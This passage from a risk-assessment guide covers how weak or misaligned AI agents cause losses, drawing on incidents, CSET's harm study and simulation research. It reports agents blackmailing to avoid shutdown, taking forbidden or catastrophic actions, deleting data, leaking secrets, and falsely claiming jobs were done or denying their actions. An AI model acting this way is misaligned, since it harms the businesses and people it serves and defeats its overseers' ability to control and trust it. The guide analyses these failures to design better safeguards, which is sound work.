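The losses mostly stayed within one organisation, although at PocketOS they also affected the rental firms and people waiting for their cars. But in 2026 several AI companies disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists cases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gibson's *Google agents attack outside companies* (2026) adds three breaches by a Google model that was supposed to attack a fictional company.

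We can learn less about weak agents from these break-ins, because at least one of them relied on a previously unknown flaw. Some of the contacts with outside systems were also fairly harmless. OpenAI's agents used US government websites in ways the company hadn't expected, but it found that they had read only public information from the SEC and had changed nothing there (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, 2026). Anthropic has reported that its own agents meddled with government websites during testing (Moon, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, 2026).

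### CSET's study of AI incidents

A handful of deletions is weak evidence for any general claim about skill and harm. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, by Hoffmann (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on a much wider range of cases. They come from the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of more than 1,200 harms and near misses involving AI or simpler algorithms.

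Hoffmann traced the chain of events from the use of an AI system to the harm in more than 200 incidents, and found six mechanisms. Those incidents weren't chosen at random, so Hoffmann then checked that the mechanisms also fitted a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | An example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude images of real people |
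| Misuse | A user does harm with a system that has a legitimate purpose | Criminals using ChatGPT to write malicious software |
| Attack on the system | Someone interferes with how the system behaves | Users tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | An Arkansas program that miscalculated home-care hours for disabled people |
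| Failure of human oversight | The people in charge don't notice or overrule a bad result | Reviewers accepting accusations of cheating from software that flagged 97% of recordings of an English test |
| Integration harm | A system that works as intended does damage in its setting | Starbucks scheduling software that left staff with unpredictable hours |

The harm is intentional in the first three mechanisms but not in the last three. AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents in the random sample. An incident can involve more than one mechanism. The Meta case, for example, combined an AI failure with a failure of human oversight.

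The scheme has no category for misaligned agents because it attributes intention only to people. Hoffmann defines AI failure broadly, as behaviour that developers and users generally don't expect, so harm from a misaligned agent would probably count as a failure. The 89 cases therefore can't show how much harm comes from mistakes and how much from wrong aims.

Hoffmann concludes that, so far, the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". Many of the harmful systems could do only one job. The Arkansas program, for example, used people's answers to a questionnaire to calculate how many hours of care each of them would get. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and its results were wrong for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. Neither the state agency nor the supplier found the error until a lawsuit forced them to look.

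The program couldn't have planned anything. The harm was large because the agency had power over people's lives and acted on the program's results. The software used on the English test was also simple, and the UK government relied on it in the same way. More than half of the tests the software flagged were eventually classed as invalid, and the government cancelled the visas of people it accused of cheating and began deporting them.

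Hoffmann therefore warns against using capability as a stand-in for risk, as many policies do when they single out models trained with a lot of computing power. CSET's *Key Takeaways From “The Mechanisms of AI Harm”* makes the same argument, but adds that the pattern may change as businesses and governments use large general-purpose models more.

The warning is convincing, but the evidence for a weak correlation is more limited than the term implies, because Hoffmann gives examples and doesn't calculate one. Calculating it from the database would be difficult, since the entries often contain little information about the system involved. In 48 of the 200 sampled incidents, Hoffmann couldn't tell whether somebody had built a system to do harm or had misused an existing one.

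A count of incidents also doesn't measure how risky each kind of system is. Specialised programs have been making decisions about large numbers of people for many years, so they would account for many of the incidents even if each one were fairly safe. To compare the risks fairly, we would need to know how many systems of each kind were in use and what they had the power to do. Hoffmann also found that most of the recorded misuse involved general-purpose models, so capability, or at least versatility, does seem to matter for some kinds of harm. The examples still show that a system with little ability can do serious harm, which is the point that matters for a weak agent.

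### The bias in incident records

The AI Incident Database relies on journalists, so Hoffmann expects it to contain too many incidents that grab attention or fit a current debate. Less dramatic harms, such as those from badly chosen scheduling software, are probably underreported. Some harms, such as the effect on students of relying too much on AI, hardly appear in the database because they don't happen as separate events.

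The agent incidents have a similar bias. A deletion is sudden and easy to describe, and an agent's abject apology makes a good headline. Crane, Lemkin and Yue all described their incidents publicly, but a large company with the same loss might prefer to keep quiet. An agent that slowly filled a database with small errors might never make the news.

Databases can also contain errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The summaries in the OECD's collection are AI-generated and labelled as such, and the PocketOS entry mentions significant data loss but not the later recovery. Early reports tend to describe a loss at its worst, so an assessor who wants to know the lasting damage from an incident should look for accounts from a week or two later.

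Incident records are useful for deciding which actions to look for on an inventory, but they can't show how often those actions happen. The Railway customer who lost a volume on 13 April asked about it on a support forum, where few reporters would look. Nobody knows how many similar losses went unreported, or how many agents with the same access have never deleted anything important.

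## Step four: allowing for bad aims, repetition and many copies

As far as anyone knows, the agents that deleted databases in 2025 and 2026 did so by mistake. An assessor worried about misalignment has to ask what an agent with bad aims would do with the same inventory of actions. Such an agent can take a harmful action deliberately and try again when it fails.

### Choosing a harmful action

Suppose the furniture shop's email agent can take 200 different actions. At the wrong moment, 198 of them would cost the shop £10 each and the other two would cost £50,000 each. If the agent's mistakes are equally likely to be any of the 200, the average mistake costs about £510. An agent that wants to harm the shop, and can tell which two actions are the expensive ones, can cause the maximum loss from a single action, £50,000.

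Real slips aren't spread evenly across the possible actions. The PocketOS agent was already working on the company's systems when it deleted the volume, so the worst action was readily available to it. A weak agent with bad aims may also fail to recognise which actions would cause large losses, especially if the harm happens out of its sight, for example when the warehouse software dispatches goods because an order's status has changed. The loss it causes would then fall between the average and the maximum.

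An agent can be misaligned without wanting any harm, just as the call-centre worker who hangs up on difficult customers has nothing against them. If the shop's agent had learned to keep the number of open complaints low, it might mark complaints as resolved without resolving them. Each act would probably do less damage than a malicious agent's, because the agent wouldn't be looking for the largest possible loss. But it would need less skill, because it would only have to learn which actions lower the number. It would also have a reason to do the same thing every day, whereas a careless agent might never repeat its mistake.

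### The arithmetic of trying again

If each try has a chance $p$ of causing the loss, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand tries is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. The chance is about 10% for a hundred tries and more than 99% for 5,000. An agent that made one try a minute would make a thousand in less than 17 hours.

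This calculation usually overstates the danger, because it assumes that nobody reacts to the failures. Suppose each failed try has a chance $q$ of alerting someone who then shuts the agent down. Every try ends in success, in a failure that someone notices, or in a failure that nobody notices, and only the last of these lets the agent continue. Even with no limit on the number of tries, the chance that the agent succeeds before someone stops it is

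$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,q}$$

The agent's chance of success is about 9% if people notice one failure in a hundred, and about 1% if they notice one in ten. So even an alarm that misses most failures helps a lot, as long as somebody acts on it. At Knight Capital, $q$ was close to zero because staff generally didn't read the warning emails.

Repeated tries can also all fail for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of companies have left a certain gap open, and that an agent succeeds on 10% of its tries at those companies and never succeeds elsewhere. The average chance per try is still one in a thousand. But a thousand tries at one company chosen at random have only about a 1% chance of success, because the gap is closed at the other 99% of companies and every try there fails.

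The formula can also underestimate the risk. An agent that learns from its failures has a better chance each time, and one that hides them lowers $q$. Learning and hiding failures both take some skill, so a weak agent should gain less from repetition than a strong one.

### What agents choose in simulations

The calculation requires a value for $p$, which we can't get from accident records for an agent with bad aims. Researchers have instead built simulations in which an agent can gain something by doing harm, and counted how often it does harm.

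Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) tested 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, where they had access to company email. In the best-known scenario, the agent reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. In another scenario, models leaked confidential documents. Explicit instructions against such behavior made it less common but did not stop it.

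*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses simulations with far higher stakes, in which agents run a war or a biology laboratory. Each agent has a short list of actions, one of which is catastrophic, such as a nuclear strike. A second model plays the rest of the world and sends mostly bad news. The agent has the authority to act, but its instructions encourage it to ask a superior when in doubt, and the superior always refuses.

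Xu and colleagues ran each of 12 models 100 times in each of four scenarios. Most models took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of runs, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet never took it in the war scenarios. In about 9,600 further runs, someone asked the agent to account for what it had done, and many of the models denied it, gave a vague answer or blamed someone else.

In a separate test, the instructions required GPT-4o to get permission before taking the catastrophic action. It took the action anyway in 0 to 10 of 1,000 runs, depending on the scenario and the superior's reply. This is a large improvement, but at 10 in 1,000, the chance of at least one such act in 100 runs is again 63%. That figure assumes the runs are independent, which is a reasonable assumption here because each run started fresh.

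*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Maryland and the company Scale AI, put agents under pressure to finish a job. It gave 12 models simulated tools for dangerous work in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Each of the 5,874 tasks came with a safe tool and a harmful one, and the agent knew that either would achieve the goal. The instructions forbade the harmful tool and described the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent then received up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline or its own replacement.

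Without the messages, the models used the harmful tool in 18.6% of tasks on average. With them, the average rose to 46.9%, ranging from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers asked whether the harmful tool was allowed, the models answered "no" over 99% of the time, so ignorance of the rules doesn't explain the result.

Some of the rise may come from repetition rather than pressure. A run without messages lasted at most 12 turns, but one with all the messages could last 156, and a single use of the harmful tool at any point counted. Repetition is unlikely to explain all of the rise, because models that gave in did so early, at pressure level 2.5 out of 12 on average, and often straight after a message arrived.

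When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its description and the warnings unchanged, the models' average use of it rose to 64.2%. This matters outside the laboratory because dangerous functions in real software usually have dull names. For example, the request that destroyed PocketOS's database deleted a "volume".

Sehwag and colleagues assume an agent that wants to finish its task and doesn't want to hurt anyone, so their results are about indifference. The models most often justified using the harmful tool on the grounds that the task required it. In the University of Maryland's *Study*, an article for general readers, Furong Huang, one of the researchers, compares today's AI to a child who plays with a toy gun in a disturbing way and might be dangerous later with a real weapon. The comparison may be too comforting, because a company can give a weak agent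 real access today.

### Whether weaker models choose better

The simulations provide little evidence that less capable models are better behaved, so they give an assessor little reason to worry less about a weak agent's aims.

Sehwag and colleagues compared each model's use of the harmful tool with its score on LMArena, a popular ranking of general ability. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of about 0.10. The paper is inconsistent about whether more capable models did slightly better or slightly worse, but with only 12 models a figure that small could easily be chance. It is more informative to compare models from the same developer:

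| Smaller model | No pressure | Pressure | Larger model | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% |

The smaller model did worse in the first two pairs. In the third, the models were about equal until the pressure began, and then the larger one did worse. Qwen 3 8B, also a small model, did worst without pressure, using the forbidden tool in 57.8% of tasks. The differences between developers are larger than most of those between sizes, which suggests that a model's training matters more than its ability.

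Xu and colleagues found that, among ordinary language models, those with stronger reasoning took the catastrophic action less often. Reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, took it unusually often despite their greater ability. Models with stronger reasoning also deceived more often, and more often acted after their superior had refused.

A weak model may therefore have a higher $p$ than a strong one, because it chooses harm more readily, and a higher $q$, because it is worse at covering up. Which effect matters more depends on the harm, since being caught greatly limits a fraud that takes a month but does little to limit a deletion that takes nine seconds.

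*Agentic Misalignment* also shows no clear relation between a model's ability and how often it blackmails. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was cheaper and less capable than Google's best model at the time, blackmailed as often as Claude Opus 4.

"Strong" in these studies also means strong by the standards of early 2025. Some agents that now count as weak are about as capable as o1, so the troubling results for reasoning models may apply to them. Those results may also be out of date, because developers have changed their training methods, and none of these percentages describes a current model.

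### Whether staged scenarios invite the behaviour

All three simulations push the agent towards the harmful act. Anthropic's researchers planted the compromising emails. Xu and colleagues included a nuclear strike in a short list of options and kept reporting bad news to the agent. In *PropensityBench*, the harmful tool was the only one that worked. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, so the agent may just be continuing the story the researchers began. If so, the percentages measure how well the researchers set up that story.

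This is a good reason not to use the percentages as estimates of $p$ for a real agent. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. Xu and colleagues also warn that their conclusions may not apply to real deployments.

The lack of a way out seems to explain part of the behaviour, but it is a weak reason to dismiss the behaviour altogether. To test whether GPT-4o acted because the setup seemed to require it to continue, Xu and colleagues added an option to abort. Catastrophic actions became much less common but still happened frequently. The models in *PropensityBench* could also give up, and on average did so at about a fifth of the pressure levels, but they were then sent the next message anyway.

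Anthropic also compared runs in which Claude Opus 4 wrote that it was probably in a test with runs in which it wrote that the situation was real. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the first group and 55.1% of the second. If the model misbehaved because it thought the scenario was fictional, one would expect the first rate to be higher. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what causes its actions.

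For an assessor, it may not matter whether the agent is acting out a story, because a model that plays a rogue agent while connected to a real database deletes real data. The assessor needs to know how often ordinary work would resemble such a story, which can't be measured from the simulations. Deadlines and failing tools are common in any office, but emails revealing an executive's affair are presumably rare.

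In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested agents in more realistic conditions. In February 2026 they gave agents their own email accounts, file storage and places in a group chat, and for two weeks twenty AI researchers tried to break the agents. The paper describes 11 case studies. One agent, Ash, wiped its own email setup to protect a secret that a visitor had told it. The email with the secret was still on the provider's server, and Ash's owner had to reinstall the email software. Another agent gave a stranger its fictional owner's bank account number.

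None of these agents appears to have had bad aims. They obeyed people they should have refused, or misjudged what their actions would do. The study therefore shows that agents with working tools will take drastic actions without a scripted plot, but not that they would seek out harm. The participants were trying hard to cause trouble, and the visitor twice confirmed the request to wipe Ash's email. The set-up did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. Shapira and colleagues wanted to prove that such failures were possible and did not estimate how often they happen.

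The agents in the study rarely took the initiative, even when told to work independently, and usually asked people for detailed instructions. This is evidence against a weak agent making a thousand attempts by itself. But when a visitor asked Ash to watch a file, it started two background programs with no stopping point and said the set-up was complete. So an agent that isn't very persistent can still start a simple program that runs indefinitely. In several cases, agents also reported a job as done when it wasn't. Such a report can keep people from noticing a failure, even if the agent has no skill at deception.

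The agents ran on two models. Ash and the agent that disclosed the bank details both ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model. Two others ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and they also carried out most of the requests that strangers made of them. The study doesn't allow a fair comparison between the models, because there were twice as many Kimi agents and the participants chose which agents to bother.

### Many agents with the same faults

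Companies that use the same model get copies of the same system. Suppose a model does something destructive under a certain combination of circumstances that comes up once in 10,000 tasks. One agent that handles 20 tasks a day would meet it about once every 500 days, and its owner might reasonably think the agent safe. Among 50,000 such agents, the combination would come up about 100 times a day.

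The earlier example, where 1% of companies had left a gap open, is also less reassuring when many companies run the same agent. At any one company, a thousand tries would probably all fail because that company has no gap. But if a thousand companies each run a copy of the same misaligned agent, about ten of them have the gap, and the agents there will probably get through it if they keep trying.

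Shapira and colleagues saw the same fault in the two agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A researcher separately asked both to remember all their conversations. Each created a file that grew with every exchange and could eventually have filled their owner's storage, and the study doesn't mention either agent warning him. Two agents are weak evidence that copies of a model share faults, and a different model might have done the same.

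The company that hosts a model can also cause faults that many agents share. One of the Kimi agents repeatedly broke off with an "unknown error" when asked about politically sensitive subjects, such as the jailing of a Hong Kong newspaper owner. Shapira and colleagues traced this to the model's Chinese provider. Other agents that use the same provider could fail in the same way, and their owners would see only the error message.

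When a provider changes its model, every agent that uses the model changes too, perhaps on the same day, much as one faulty CrowdStrike update reached millions of machines. The number of recipients $n$ in the earlier formula, $n \times c$, can therefore be very large even when each agent has little access.

Agents can also end up on computers without the owners' consent. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that installed an agent on thousands of computers this way.

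Using the same model everywhere also has advantages. When a fault appears at one company, all the others learn of it, and the developer can correct every copy at once. This works well when a fault causes many small losses, because the first few reveal the problem, but badly when the fault is triggered everywhere at the same moment, such as on the first day of a new tax year. An assessor at a single company should at least ask whether its suppliers and its bank depend on the same model.

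### Volume in place of skill

The best real-world evidence that cheap agents can do harm by persistence comes from misuse. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, in which three of its officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the officials as saying that attackers were combining automated attack software with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models. The effects on victims ranged from outages to intrusions into their systems.

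The attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the software also gave them no new capability. The NCSC said the software's advantages over a human attacker were that it worked faster, searched exhaustively, learned instantly from its failures and cost little to run on a large scale.

An earlier case shows the same thing. In February 2026 Amazon described an attacker, apparently with little skill, who had used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in at least 55 countries over five weeks, or about 17 devices a day. Krebs on Security reports that the attacker moved on from well-defended targets to softer ones. Because the attacker could choose among targets worldwide, a success rate too low to be useful against any particular organisation was enough.

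In both cases a person wanted the harm and directed the AI to cause it, and may not have had to do much more. Johnson describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which someone gave a model only rudimentary instructions, and the model found a way in after 90 minutes. But much of the ability came from the attack software around the model, which few companies would give to an agent that answers email. The NCSC's statement, as reported, gives no figure for the rise, so it is hard to tell how much of the year's hacking involves cheap models.

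The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future software might be designed more for stealth. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Repeated clumsy attempts are dangerous mainly where nobody is watching for the early failures.

A misaligned agent in a single company is in a worse position than these attackers because it can't leave for an easier target. It can only look for gaps in the systems it can reach, and if the company has closed the obvious ones, a weak agent may never find another. If thousands of copies of the same agent were working across many companies, some would already be at easier targets.

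## Step five: checking the barriers, with a worked assessment

By now the assessor knows what the agent can reach and which of its actions could cause large losses. How often one of those actions does cause a loss depends on the barriers around it, so the assessor needs to know how often each barrier fails and whether one fault could make several fail at once.

### Protections in rough order of strength

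Haddon didn't rank his ten strategies, but for AI agents the ones that act early are usually stronger, because less has to go right afterwards. If a payment company holds the furniture shop's card numbers, the shop's email agent can't leak them from the shop's files, whatever its aims. The shop does have to pay a fee and depend a little more on a supplier.

Not storing the hazard is especially valuable against leaks. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for undoing an action exactly: someone must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible for the action must be able to restore that state without help, and outsiders must not have seen the changed state or acted on it. Once a card number has leaked, the last condition can never be met, however many backups the shop has.

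Permanent damage seems to be common when agents go wrong. Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files (*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 2026). Where a report made clear whether recovery was possible, the loss was partly or wholly permanent in 40% of cases, took substantial work to repair in 29%, and was easy to repair in 31%. People are probably more likely to post about files they lost for good, so the true share of permanent losses may be lower.

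If the shop has to store the hazard, it can reduce it. For data, that means discarding old records. For authority, it means least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the permissions the job requires. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies the principle at five levels:

- which tools the agent can see
- whether the current step needs the tool
- which record, recipient or amount the tool can act on
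- how much data the tool returns
- how much authority the agent can pass to a helper agent

For refunds, the limit on records and amounts matters most. A tool that can refund only the order under discussion, up to the order's price, can't empty the shop's bank account in one go.

These limits have to be outside the model. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* points out that such limits hold whatever the model does. A model's own restraint is less dependable. Even the models that did comparatively well in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, sometimes chose a more powerful tool than they needed. Written instructions are also unreliable. In 56 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent didn't follow an instruction. In 28 of those, the instruction had dropped out of the text the model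 was working from, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, and a better model alone wouldn't fix that.

Spending and rate limits also reduce the hazard, because they slow losses that build up over time, even if nobody is watching. If software had enforced Knight Capital's $2 million limit, the trading would probably have stopped almost at once.

Limits are easy to set but crude. A refund limit of £200 a day will delay some legitimate refunds, for example after a delivery of damaged tables. If the limit applies to each agent separately, 50 agents can still pay out £10,000 a day. Rate limits also do little when a single action can cause the whole loss, because an agent limited to one deletion a day can still delete the database.

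A delay, such as the 48 hours that Railway now applies to every deleted volume, works better for that kind of action. The data takes up storage for two more days, and the delay is a nuisance when someone wants private data gone immediately.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in 8 of them the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the change looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before (99% of the time) and interrupted the user less. The test of destructive side effects was small, and the designers ran it themselves. The idea still seems sound for files, though it can't take back an email that someone has read.

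Most agent systems probably lack anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents and found only 27 that offered any way to roll back what an agent had done. Ways to reverse outside effects such as payments were rarer still. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 published tools by how reversible their effects are. Of the 203 tools that can change something, they put 115 in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. These labels are debatable, since only 75 of 148 stayed the same when Sufi reviewed them with an AI's help, and nearly all the others moved to a less reversible class.

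Undoing an action can also do damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file deleted whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the two versions kept both people's work when they had edited separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

Stock exchanges use another kind of delay. American exchanges normally pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% below the previous day's close, which happened four times in March 2020. The shop could have software suspend its agent after ten refunds in an hour until someone has reviewed them. But halts can backfire. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016 and dropped it within a week, after it closed the market early on two days. Critics thought traders had rushed to sell before the halt began. For the shop, the main drawback would be false alarms that leave customers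 waiting. A halt also wouldn't have protected PocketOS, because a single request did all the damage.

The next protection is a sandbox, a closed-off area of a computer where an agent can work freely, separated from what it could damage outside. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic found that sandboxing cut the number of approval requests in Claude Code by 84%. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox was a poor fit for the work. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate jobs such as running tests, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox pushed users to turn it off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it.

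For a database, separation mainly means backups that the agent's credentials can't open, like the copies that rescued PocketOS. With a separate nightly backup, the shop would lose at most a day's orders. The backup needs storage and some staff time, because someone has to practise restoring it. The broadcaster of *The Challenge Sverige* found out too late that its backup hadn't worked.

Detection and repair come last because the damage has already happened. The agent is a poor source of information about it. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing was wrong 68% of the time. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the timing was recorded, and later or never in the rest. The shop could have a separate program count the order records every hour and raise an alarm if the number drops.

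### Why human approval is a weak barrier

Many companies rely instead on a person to approve what the agent does. Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen (2025), writing from the perspective of their employer, the energy company Equinor, argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* that proposals for managing AI risk rely too much on people as the final barrier. In Haddon's terms, approval is an active protection, like the seat-belt buzzer.

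Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate proves little by itself. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study of 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, the tester saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

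The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than people are at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Other evidence also points to fatigue. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

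People who check an agent's finished work may become less strict too. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

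Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, partly because the reviewers commented less. That argument isn't very strong, since reviewers with good reasons to trust the code would also find less to comment on. The agents may have improved during the study, and Yu and colleagues didn't directly measure the code's quality.

Software may do the routine checking better than people. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline during long sessions. Anthropic sells the product and commissioned the comparison, so a similar result from someone else would be more convincing. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

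People seem to review an agent's overall plans more carefully than its individual requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably unsuitable rather than dangerous. *From Delegation to Action Approval* also reports that experienced users let the agent approve more of its own actions but interrupt it more often, so they may be replacing approval in advance with intervention during the work.

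Approving the shop's 200 daily replies at 30 seconds each would take the staff 100 minutes a day, and they would probably stop reading properly well before the end. If only deletions and large refunds needed approval, they might see a few requests a week. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that each request also show whether the user could recover from the action, which would help most when a deletion sounds routine.

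### Reason's model and the arithmetic of layers

Since every barrier has weaknesses, organisations usually use several. James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, compares these barriers to slices of Swiss cheese in *Human error* (2000). The holes in the slices keep opening, closing and moving, and an accident usually happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

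Some holes come from what Reason calls active failures, the slips and rule-breaking of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from latent conditions, such as a badly designed procedure or too few staff, which may do no harm for years. He compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time, and latent conditions to the swamp where they breed. At PocketOS, the agent's request was roughly an active failure, while the token's excessive permissions were a latent condition that someone could have found months earlier.

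Engineers turn this picture into a number by multiplying. If a dangerous action happens $\lambda$ times a year, and the barriers against it fail independently with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots, p_n$, then

$$\text{losses per year} = \lambda \times p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

Here is an example for the furniture shop, with invented numbers. The shop now lets its agent tidy the order database as well as answer email. The agent does 200 tasks a day, and once in every 10,000 tasks it mistakenly tries to delete all the live orders. That makes

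$$\frac{200 \times 365}{10{,}000} = 7.3 \text{ attempts a year}$$

A member of staff has to confirm each deletion, and this fails to stop a bad one one time in ten. The backup fails one time in twenty. The shop should then expect

$$7.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.05 = 0.0365 \text{ losses a year}$$

or about one in 27 years. This doesn't mean 27 safe years followed by an accident. The chance of a loss is about 3.6% in any year, including the first. If losing the orders would cost £50,000, the average cost is about £1,800 a year, which the shop can compare with the price of another barrier.

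The multiplication is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Suppose that one credential controls both the confirmation and the backup, and that whenever the confirmation fails, the backup fails too. The shop should then expect $7.3 \times 0.1 = 0.73$ losses a year, or one every 16 months. That is twenty times as many as if the barriers failed independently, and the backup prevents none of them. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several barriers at once.

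The table shows that even a small overlap matters. In the last row, the barriers are still independent, but the failure rate is that of Anthropic's testers, who approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands.

| Barriers | Expected losses a year | About one loss every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 50 days |
| Confirmation only | 0.73 | 16 months |
| Confirmation and independent backup | 0.0365 | 27 years |
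| One in ten confirmation failures also defeats the backup | 0.106 | 9 years |
| Every confirmation failure also defeats the backup | 0.73 | 16 months |
| Independent backup, staff as inattentive as the testers | 0.315 | 3 years |

Barriers can fail together even when they don't share a credential. In Anthropic's study, the testers missed 910 of the dangerous commands and the automatic check missed 116. If those failures had been independent, about 100 commands would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so adding a person as a second barrier would have helped very little. They caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so commands that were hard for the software to recognise were apparently hard for people too.

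Ringstad and colleagues say that technical barriers should be independent of each other "as far as practicable". The assessor can check whether each pair of barriers shares a login, a supplier or a person who might be unavailable. In this example, moving the backup to a separate account with its own login is probably the cheapest large improvement.

The probabilities are often little more than guesses. Even if the shop practises restoring its backup ten times without a problem, a backup that fails one time in five would pass all ten tests about 11% of the time. The sum is therefore more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting when the next loss will happen.

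### What changes if the agent is misaligned

The 7.3 attempts a year were accidents. A misaligned agent that wants to delete the orders could try on every task, so we can't use the accident rate to estimate how often it would try. Reason's model doesn't help much here because it emphasises randomness over deliberate action, as *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes.

With the same independent barriers, each attempt has a 0.5% chance of causing a permanent loss. An agent that made 200 attempts a day would have about a 63% chance of causing such a loss on the first day, if nobody reacted to the failures and the attempts were independent. The design that seemed good for 27 years might therefore fail within a week.

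The shop can improve these odds a great deal by suspending the agent after the first deletion that staff refuse or have to repair. The agent then effectively gets one attempt, and its chance of success falls back to 0.5%. With an agent that only makes mistakes, this rule would cause about seven interruptions a year. A refused request is therefore worth investigating, but a busy employee may just click "no" and carry on.

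The shop still can't know how often a misaligned agent would try. An agent might behave well for a year because nothing in its work gave it a reason to delete anything, then try constantly after its instructions change. So the assessor also needs to estimate the largest loss the agent could cause, which doesn't depend on how often it tries. To do this, they assume that the agent takes the worst action available and that any barrier fails if it depends on the agent's good behaviour or a person's attention.

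If the backup is in a separate account and someone has recently tested it, the worst deletion would lose a day's orders and the time needed to restore the others. The company could lose the whole database if the agent's own credential can erase the backup. A confirmation box makes the loss less frequent but no smaller. Removing permissions, capping payments and separating backups all reduce its size, so they are better safeguards for a company worried that its agent has bad aims.

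This test can be too strict, because requiring every conceivable loss to be small would rule out most useful agents and most employees. Any employee with a key could burn the shop down, but the owner still hands out keys because they know something about people in general and have met this person. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a new model's aims. The owner can still reasonably use the agent without knowing how often it would try to cause harm, as long as the shop could survive the largest loss. If that loss would close the business, the owner shouldn't rely on a figure like "one in 27 years" alone to decide.

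### Leveson's criticism and the systems approach

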